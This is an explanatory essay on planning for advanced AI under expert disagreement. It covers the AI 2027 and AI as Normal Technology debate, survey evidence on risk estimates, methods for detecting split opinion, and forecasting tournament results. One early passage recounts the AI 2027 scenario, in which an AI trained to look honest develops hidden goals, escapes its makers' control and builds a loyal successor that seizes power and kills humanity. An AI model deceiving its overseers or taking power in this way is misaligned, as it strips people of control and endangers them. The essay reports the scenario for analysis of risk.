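# Planning for advanced AI when experts are split between low and high estimates of risk

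## Who disagrees about advanced AI, and why planners need to care

Specialists disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, and governments, companies and foundations have to plan while the disagreement lasts. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 forecasters and specialists with opposed views work on the question together for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that by the end the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 20%.

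People in the sceptical camp give AI catastrophe by 2100 a very low probability, roughly 1 in 800, while people in the concerned camp give it a high one, roughly 1 in 5. Even the lower figure is worrying, and many of the sceptics thought so themselves. Still, planners would write different budgets and laws for each estimate.

A planner who asks for advice will hear mostly from five kinds of people. Machine-learning researchers design and train the systems, and most of them do not work on risk. AI safety specialists study how a system might escape its makers' control or help someone do great harm, and how to prevent this. Many took up the work because they were already worried about the danger, so their estimates are likely to be high, though that doesn't make them wrong. Staff of AI companies see new models before the public does, and they have a commercial interest in people believing that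 those models matter. Economists and policy analysts know the history of earlier technologies and the laws governing them. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on near-term world events, and few of them specialize in AI.

Views on the risk vary within each of these groups. Two of the eleven sceptics in the 2023 study were domain experts, and a champion forecaster co-wrote one of the best-known alarming scenarios.

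### Two pictures of the future

That scenario is *AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to help its programmers build better AI faster, and each new system speeds up work on the next. In March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which Lifland described on the Lawfare podcast as a system as good as the best human coder, only much faster and cheaper. Hundreds of thousands of copies go to work on the next system. By September the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and by December its AI far outdoes the best humans at every cognitive task. Along the way, the company loses control of its AI. Training rewards the systems for succeeding at tasks and, outside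 a narrow range, rewards answers that merely look honest as much as honest ones, so the systems end up with goals that differ from the ones their makers wrote down. Staff find signs of this, but a committee of company and government representatives, with a Chinese rival two months behind, votes 6–4 to keep using the system. The system then builds a successor loyal to itself, which gathers trust and power for two years and in mid-2030 wipes out humanity with biological weapons. *AI 2027* also has a second ending, in which the company slows down and people stay in control.

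The year in the title of *AI 2027* has misled readers. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, but their median estimates were later. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk written jointly with their best-known critics, gives three of the authors' medians for a demanding version of AGI: 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 some months later. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written, so a missed date is fairly weak evidence against the authors' views. It would be much stronger evidence against them if AI took over the coding and research hardly sped up.

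The critics, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects to take decades. Researchers have to invent a method, firms have to turn it into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work to use them, and each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners had electric dynamos for nearly 40 years before the gains showed up in productivity figures, because the gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same obstacles to adoption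 will keep people in control, because people won't trust an AI system with large matters until it has worked well on small ones, and a firm gains nothing from a system it can't steer. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of striking the earth, until better measurements settled the question. They worry more about inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust.

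Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of catastrophe and distrust other people's estimates, so only their overall argument places them in the sceptical camp.

The *AI 2027* team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace, not cautious ones such as hospitals. In their view, the users who matter most are the AI laboratories, which face little regulation and already use their own newest models. They expect a self-improvement loop to start there within two to ten years and to produce systems that can get around the obstacles outside. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this by arguing that benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, so their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. The two sides disagree about whether extreme capability inside a laboratory can overcome the slowness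 of everything around it. The history of electric motors can't settle this, because motors never did research to improve their own design, and the loop's defenders can't point to a case where it has run its full course. Narayanan and Kapoor remark on their AI as Normal Technology website that contradictory worldviews can each look like a tautology to the people who hold them, so planners should not count on another essay to end the argument.

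### Three disputes that people run together

Both documents address how soon very capable AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and what to do about it. Each document's answers fit together so well that readers tend to accept or reject all of them. But these are separate disputes, and many people combine answers from both sides.

Some of the apparent disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive is about what would count as an arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040 under that definition, but we can infer very little from that about when AI could replace a working professional. The 2023 study used a harder test, AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically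 relevant domains. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the two camps gave nearly the same median chance of its arrival by 2100, 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics did expect a longer wait than the concerned for AI far beyond human ability. A person can think powerful AI is very likely this century and still put the chance of catastrophe near one in a thousand.

An estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 depends on when the forecaster expects the danger to arrive as well as how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who expects AI to become lethal in 2200 will therefore give a very low number and look like an optimist. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next thousand years. A planner given an estimate of 0.1% should ask whether the forecaster thinks AI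 is safe or expects the danger to come later.

The writer Derek Thompson is a clearer example of a mixed position. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but disagrees with them about the danger. He points to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leans towards "extraordinary" rules that would stop companies from selling products the government judges too dangerous. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

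People who agree about the danger don't necessarily agree about policy either. Some who regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) as a grave threat want an international agreement to halt work on it. Others want states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that races ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI makes some attacks easier but oppose most limits on who may have powerful models. They would rather build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, through measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and security testing for hospitals and power grids.

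### Why the middle suits neither world

A planner with no stake in the dispute may want to choose a figure between the two estimates, but the midpoint depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which treats every tenfold step as the same distance, is about 1.5%. Suppose the planner settles on 5%.

An insurer who knows the size of a loss and the price of cover can work from an average of experts' probability estimates. AI policy is harder because the camps disagree about what the measures do, as well as about how likely disaster is. Narayanan and Kapoor give the clearest example, which is nonproliferation. This means limiting who has powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. If superintelligence is coming, nonproliferation helps by giving governments fewer projects to watch.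 If AI is a normal technology, the same policy strengthens a handful of firms, leaves everyone exposed to the same flaws, and keeps useful tools from the people who defend computer networks. Open release would make monitoring harder in the first case and reduce these problems in the second.

A policy based on a 5% estimate might require licences for the few largest models and leave the rest unlicensed. If the concerned camp is right, dangerous abilities would still reach the unlicensed models a little later, perhaps only months later if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how closely open models follow the leaders. If the sceptics are right, the country would have paid for a licensing office and sheltered its biggest AI firms from competition to guard against something that was never going to happen. Nobody in either camp would have designed this compromise, though it isn't worthless, since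 it might give defenders time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that compromise is "unlikely to work". They are a party to the dispute, and their claim is too strong as a general rule. They themselves call compromise healthy for research funding, where a bit more money for each side's questions does a bit more good, and they consider transparency useful whichever side is right. Compromise goes wrong with two kinds of measure, which together make up a good deal of AI policy: those that do nothing until they are strong enough, and those that help if one side is right but do damage if the other is.

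Planners who split the difference between low and high estimates of risk can end up with a plan that suits neither outcome. Suppose one engineer tells a river town's council that a four-metre flood is almost impossible in the next fifty years, and another, equally well qualified, puts the chance at one in five. The council compromises and builds a two-metre wall. A four-metre flood would still go over the top, and if none comes, the town has spent the money and lost its view of the river.

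The council could also install river gauges and sirens, store pumps and rehearse an evacuation. These measures would give it preparedness, the ability, built in advance, to act well if the event occurs. It could decide against a wall but still buy the strip of land along the bank and lay foundations strong enough to carry four metres of concrete later. This would be a hedge, a cost accepted now to limit the losses if the view it did not act on proves right. Or it could combine these measures, add a riverside park that can flood without much harm, and keep new houses off the low ground. An engineer certain of the flood would rather build the wall today, and one certain of dry weather would rather build the houses, but the town can live with the park and the foundations in both cases. Such a plan is robust, meaning that it does acceptably well under every view taken seriously, though it may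 not be the best under any of them.

Finding the equivalent for AI takes several steps, in order. The planner first checks whether opinion really has two peaks with few people between them. If most experts instead put the risk somewhere around 5%, that is like the town having one flood forecast with a wide margin of error, and a wall of middling height may be sensible. The planner then decides how much weight forecasters and AI experts have earned, and looks at the attempts to make opponents work together and why the gap remained. After that, the planner can choose whether to combine the estimates or keep them apart, look for a plan that holds up whichever camp is right, and identify the measures that both camps already support. Larger commitments can be made in stages, each tied to a trigger, which is an observable event named in advance that sets off an agreed change of plan. The planner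 can then compare the result with what institutions have done so far.

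## Checking whether expert opinion really splits in two

The Forecasting Research Institute picked the 22 people behind the figures of 0.12% and 20% because they disagreed, so their answers would have fallen into two clusters whatever other experts believed. A planner who wants to know whether experts in general divide like this needs surveys whose organisers invited people without first checking their views.

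### Four shapes of opinion

Suppose the council of the river town asks a hundred engineers, instead of two, for the chance of a four-metre flood in the next fifty years. Most might answer near 5%, with fewer answers towards 0.5% on one side and 30% on the other. These answers form one wide peak, so although the engineers disagree a good deal, anyone who settles on 5% roughly agrees with most of them.

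Or sixty engineers might say 3% or less while the rest give answers ranging up to 80%. This distribution is skewed, with one peak and a long tail. The few very high answers pull the mean (the average) well above the median (the middle answer when all are put in order). A mean three times the median is good evidence of a tail but no evidence of a second peak.

Opinion is bimodal when the answers form two peaks with few between them. Of a hundred engineers, forty-five might say roughly 0.1%, another forty-five roughly 20%, and the other ten something in between. A figure of 3% would match almost nobody's estimate, and the council should find out what each group knows or assumes that the other does not.

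The council could get the same chart by writing to fifty engineers who work for a housebuilder and fifty who work for a maker of flood walls, then plotting their replies together. The middle would be empty because the council hadn't asked the engineers whose views fall there. The chart would be accurate about those hundred people but a poor guide to the profession. The council couldn't detect this problem by statistical analysis of the replies, because it comes from the choice of whom to ask.

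Even a good sample can look divided if a summary sorts every answer into one of two groups. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents could choose to agree or disagree only weakly, and the two totals don't show how many did.

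### How a chart can make or lose a peak

On a percentage chart with bars ten points wide, an engineer who puts the chance of a flood at 0.1% falls in the same bar as one who puts it at 5%, although the second thinks a flood is fifty times as likely. Forecasters who work with small probabilities therefore often use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. With base-10 logarithms, 0.1% becomes −3.0, 1% becomes −2.0, 10% becomes −0.95 and 50% becomes 0. Each tenfold increase at the low end covers about the same distance on this scale, so two camps at 0.1% and 5% appear as separate groups.

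The percentage scale can also create peaks. If a group's answers form a single bell curve in log-odds, centred on 50%, and fewer than about two thirds of them fall between 20% and 80%, the same answers have two peaks on a percentage chart, one near 0% and the other near 100%. (The exact condition is a standard deviation above √2 in natural log-odds.) This happens because the percentage scale squeezes nearly certain answers into the last few points at each end. A claim of two peaks is much more convincing if it holds on both scales.

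A weakness of log-odds is that they can't represent an answer of 0%, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An analyst who wants to keep those answers has to replace the zeros with some small number, which creates a peak at that number.

People also tend to give round numbers. When asked for a small probability, they say 0%, 1%, 5% or 10%, and hardly anyone says 7%. Some say 50% when they mean they have no idea. A chart with narrow bars will therefore have spikes at these numbers and gaps between them, but the gaps don't necessarily mean that nobody's view falls there.

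Answer ranges of unequal width can also mislead. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that users of AI systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. Of those who replied, 26% chose a chance below 10%, 35% chose 10–40%, 20% chose 40–60%, 15% chose 60–90% and 5% chose a higher chance. Per ten percentage points, the shares are 26%, 12%, 10%, 5% and 5%, so answers are most concentrated below 10%. A chart with one bar per range would instead peak at 10–40%, because that range is three times as wide as the lowest one. An open-ended range such as "50% or more" is worse, since it can group people with very different estimates.

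In 1985 the statisticians J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published a formal check, the dip test. The analyst first draws a cumulative curve, which gives, for each value x, the share of people who answered x or less. If opinion has one peak, the curve steepens up to the peak and flattens after it. If opinion has two, the curve steepens, flattens across the gap and steepens again. The analyst then looks for the one-peaked curve that fits the data most closely. The dip is the largest vertical distance that still remains between the two:

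D = min over one-peaked curves G of ( max over x of |F(x) − G(x)| )

F is the cumulative curve of the survey answers. The dip, D, is close to zero for one-peaked data and approaches 0.25 when half the people give one answer and half give another. To check whether a dip could be due to chance, the analyst draws many samples of the same size from a flat distribution, the one-peaked shape most easily mistaken for two peaks. With a hundred answers, only one in twenty of these samples has a dip above about 0.047.

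Round answers can make this test find a split that isn't there. Answers pile up at 5% and 10%, and these piles are real peaks in the data, so with thousands of answers the test will reject a single peak even if the underlying opinion is smooth. An analyst can avoid this by replacing each round answer with a random value from the range it probably stands for. In small samples, the test tends to miss real splits. With 22 answers, the dip has to exceed roughly 0.1 for the test to reject a single peak.

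### The probabilities AI researchers give

Grace and colleagues describe the largest survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities of disaster. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

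| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if machines come to outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

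The mean answer was about 16% on the plain extinction question, three times the median, and 9% on the question about outcomes. A minority therefore gave very high answers, and "skewed" is a fair description. But if experts formed two camps, very few answers should fall between them. On the outcomes question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and the remaining 20% gave answers in the narrow range between. Answers are concentrated in that range even on a log-odds scale, where the range from 10% to 90% is nearly six times as wide but contains at most 38% of answers.

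Some people wrote 5% because it is a round number, and someone who would have said 3% if pressed may well have done so. But people who believe the risk is one in a thousand have no reason to write 5%. We can't tell from the figures whether there is a second, smaller peak far below 1%, because we don't know what the people who wrote 0% or 1% would have answered on a finer scale. Even if there is, many of the estimates would still be in the middle.

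The cluster of answers at 5% also explains why the median hardly moves. The median for the "extremely bad" outcome has been 5% in every round since 2016, even though the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023. But a small difference in answers can also double the median. It was 10% on the question about loss of control, where 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 5% on the general question, where 47% did. Answers to the general question should have been at least as high, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Planners should therefore give little weight to the gap between a 5% and a 10% median.

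Most respondents were also neither pure optimists nor pure pessimists. Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, and that 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance. More than half of those asked about other people's fears for the future attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, so a researcher can apparently think the public is confused about AI and still see a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

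Expert opinion on dates is better described as widely spread than as split in two. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a quarter of experts put the chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The combined forecast of Grace's respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but only by 2116 that they could do every *occupation*. Respondents were assigned to one question or the other at random. An analyst who plotted all the answers together as forecasts of "human-level AI" might well find two peaks 69 years apart and mistake the effect of wording for a split between two schools of thought.

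The respondents answered three years ago, and AI has advanced a great deal since. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024. In October 2025 it was still promising the results soon, but they do not seem to have come out.

### Who answered, and whether the questions pushed them

The survey's headline number drew immediate criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and others objected to its framing and questioned whether the respondents were typical. Both objections matter for how opinion is distributed as well as for its average. If researchers who find talk of extinction silly ignored the invitation, the survey would be missing many of the sceptics.

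Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so few people could have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit partway through. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have filled in a survey out of fear of AI. Grace did find that people who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates of risk, which could have made the survey's overall estimate too low.

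Some researchers did refuse because of their opinions. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that this was true of perhaps 10% of those who did not reply, though she doubts it. Suppose the 10% figure is right, all of these researchers would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who took part. The missing sceptics then make up eight or nine of every hundred people invited. Including them lowers the share who give at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from 38% to about 35%, and the median stays at 5%. The results would split into two camps only if such refusals were several times more common, or if the other non-respondents were very different from the people who took part.

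The complaint about framing is harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues report an experiment by another team in which college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the researchers asked the question. The low answers came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and feels obliged to give a whole number will write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that the respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. This is a good defence of the median, but not of the lowest answers. Grace would not be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. A planner can therefore learn from the survey how many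 AI researchers are worried, but not whether the unworried ones put the risk at one in a hundred or one in a million.

### Asking for the biggest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that asking AI researchers for probabilities is a mistake, because it treats them as people with privileged knowledge of the future and reveals little about how varied or uncertain their views are. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed are about 4% of the number invited.

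Their main question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Existential risk was at 3%. A separate category for keeping AI aligned with human values and under control was at 4%, and some of those respondents may have had similar dangers in mind.

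O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and not as a potential superintelligence. The full headline of their Responsible AI UK summary is "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". The survey question can't support an answer that strong. A homeowner whose biggest worry is burglary may still think there is a 5% chance of a fire, and will probably buy insurance. The AI Impacts survey had respondents rate eleven dangers separately, and 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, though far fewer people would name that as their single greatest worry.

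The two surveys are compatible. Only about a tenth of the AI Impacts respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Most AI researchers seem to think little about extinction, and give it a probability of a few percent when they have to give a number in a survey. The London survey can't show whether opinion has one peak or two, because its categories have no order, but it is evidence against the idea that a large share of the profession is preoccupied with catastrophe.

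Answers to policy questions have their own distribution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. "Much slower" got 5%, "somewhat slower" 30%, the current speed 27%, "somewhat faster" 23% and "much faster" 16%. These answers form a single broad peak, with 35% favouring slower progress.

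The large difference between 35% and more than half, three years apart, may not mean that experts changed their minds, because Grace's question did not offer stopping as an option and the two surveys may have drawn on quite different people. A planner should first check the later survey's sample, response rate and exact wording. Either way, a majority for slowing down doesn't show how likely its members think catastrophe is. Someone who gives a 2% chance of extinction could easily support a slower pace, and so could someone mainly concerned about jobs.

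### A group with no sceptics in it

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. Among the 59 respondents who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

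The most common answers fell between 20% and 29%, and the organisers noted a second cluster at 50% and above. It is safer to read these answers as one peak with a long tail than as a split among people who are worried about AI. The second cluster covers 45 percentage points, while the first covers ten, and it begins at the most popular round number on the scale. Nine people gave 70% or more. The attendees also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. Some counted any future in which machines hold power, and others counted only a future that has lost nearly all human values, so two people with the same expectations could give different numbers.

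None of the 59 summit guests gave an answer below 5%, whereas 42% of the AI Impacts respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below that level. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the summit clearly drew its guests from the side with higher estimates. If an analyst charted these 59 answers with those of an equal number of superforecasters, whose median in a 2022 tournament was below 1%, the chart would show two peaks because it left out the thousands of AI researchers whose estimates fall between the two groups.

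The image of experts split between almost no risk and a one-in-five risk comes largely from comparisons of this kind. It accurately describes committed sceptics and committed worriers, who often reached their views after long thought, but it is wrong about AI researchers in general. Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are skewed and vary widely, and a great many are near 5%.

A planner who settles on 5% therefore has more support than the two medians suggest. But a half-strength policy, such as licensing only the largest models, would still suit neither outcome.

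### A question on which experts do split

For comparison, foreign policy experts have split into two groups over how widely the ability to build frontier AI will have spread by 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked them about this in the spring of 2026 in a questionnaire called *AI and the Next Global Order*. They answered by moving a slider between two or three actors able to build such systems at one end and dozens at the other. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses. Of these, 46% expected the capability to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread, and only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale.

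Brandt and Segal call the answers bimodal without reporting a formal test, but their percentages are enough to check the claim. In a distribution with one peak, answers never become denser farther from the peak. The band from 40 to 60 held 10% of the answers, so with only one peak, each of the two twenty-point bands on at least one side of it could hold no more than 10%, or 20% for that whole side. But at least 36% of respondents scored below 40 and at least 44% scored above 60, which no one-peaked distribution can produce. The dip test also suggests more than one peak. If the people in the middle band divide evenly around 50, the dip is at least 0.035, and a sample of this size would exceed about 0.025 by chance only one time in twenty.

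CFR invited its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes, so it did not create the split by recruiting two camps. The same people also used a slider to rate whether international AI governance will be coherent by 2035. More than 80% scored below 50, and the median was 29, with a modest tail towards greater coherence. That pattern is quite different from the split on the first question, so the slider by itself evidently doesn't push people to the ends of the scale.

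CFR attributes the disagreement to two incompatible views of how AI will develop. One group expects better systems to keep needing enormous computing power, which only a few organisations can afford. The other expects new methods or chips to make frontier systems cheap. Brandt and Segal also say that respondents may have understood "diffusion" differently. This deserves some weight because the slider's labels jump from "2-3 actors" to "dozens", so a respondent who expected eight capable companies would have had to guess where to put the marker.

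Age accounts for part of the split. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with only 32% of those aged 65 and over. But both groups are still divided, with a large minority in each holding the opposite view.

A planner can't treat this question like the one about catastrophe. Export controls and licences for a handful of companies make sense if frontier AI stays with two or three actors, but are close to useless if dozens can build it. A plan that assumes ten or fifteen actors would be based on a forecast few of these experts hold.

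### The doubt inside each expert

All these surveys reduce a person to one number or one position on a slider. But an expert who says 2035 may mean "almost certainly between 2034 and 2036" or "perhaps 2035, perhaps 2060". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a study that collects forecasts about AI from 339 experts, separates this private doubt from the disagreement between people. Its method relies on a standard identity. If the analyst pools all the experts' probability distributions, then

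total variance = average variance within each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

The two parts turned out to be about equal. To see how much uncertainty that is, suppose one expert expects some milestone in 2030 and another expects it in 2040, and each has a bell-shaped forecast with a standard deviation of five years. Each central estimate is five years from the average of 2035, so the variance between the experts is 25, the same as the variance within each forecast. The sum of two equal bell curves has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. These centres are exactly two standard deviations apart, so the combined forecast has a single, flat-topped peak. Even if the panel's experts did belong to two equal camps with forecasts shaped like these, their own uncertainty would be just enough to keep the combined forecast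 from having two peaks.

The panel's result is an average over many questions about AI, and it may not hold for the chance of catastrophe, where some sceptics and some worried experts are very confident. For the questions it does cover, settling the disagreement would remove only part of a planner's uncertainty. If every expert on the panel adopted the same central estimate but stayed as unsure as they are now, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast would fall by only about 30%.

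## Deciding how much weight forecasters and AI experts have earned

In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 below half a percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. If one group had clearly earned more trust, a planner could use something close to its estimate and worry less about the disagreement.

Past accuracy is a sensible basis for deciding how much weight to give a forecaster. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, analysed two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that people with a record of high accuracy tend to keep it. But those questions were about world politics and were answered soon enough to score, so the same skill may not carry over to AI, or to events 75 years away.

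### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she probably swapped the two figures, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts specialised in several kinds of risk, including nuclear war and pandemics, and only about 30 gave forecasts as AI experts.

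The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next they worked in mixed teams, and finally they read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. The Institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

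| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

"Catastrophe" here means that AI kills more than 10% of all people within a five-year period, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither definition covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so these figures are not directly comparable with estimates of existential catastrophe.

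The experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, discussion had not materially changed either side's views, though both had a financial reason to share their best arguments.

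Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's answers, gives the sceptics only limited support. Among the top-scoring fifth of participants, the median estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, far below the figures for each whole group. But only five experts were in that fifth. Hadshar also notes that the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so this advantage is weak evidence that their forecasts are right.

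The smallest numbers in the table deserve little trust as exact values. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. He thinks the tournament's figures could be too high or too low, and that they are mainly useful for comparing the groups.

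### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks. Three of these covered the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about the year AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

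| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. Suppose a planner starts out trusting the groups equally and treats the four results as a single event, AI improving unexpectedly fast. The experts gave that a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%, so the odds move to about 2.5 to 1 in the experts' favour. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the probabilities would give about 65 to 1, which is far too strong. Better language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who underestimated those models would have been wrong every time. Odds nearer 2.5 to 1 are more reasonable, and they apply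 only to forecasts of how fast AI improves.

Part of the experts' advantage may come from a habit of expecting rapid change in one's own field. The same habit would have made forecasts about clean energy less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The clean energy experts were not the same people as the AI experts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

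Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The tournament's best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Expertise and forecasting skill did matter, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

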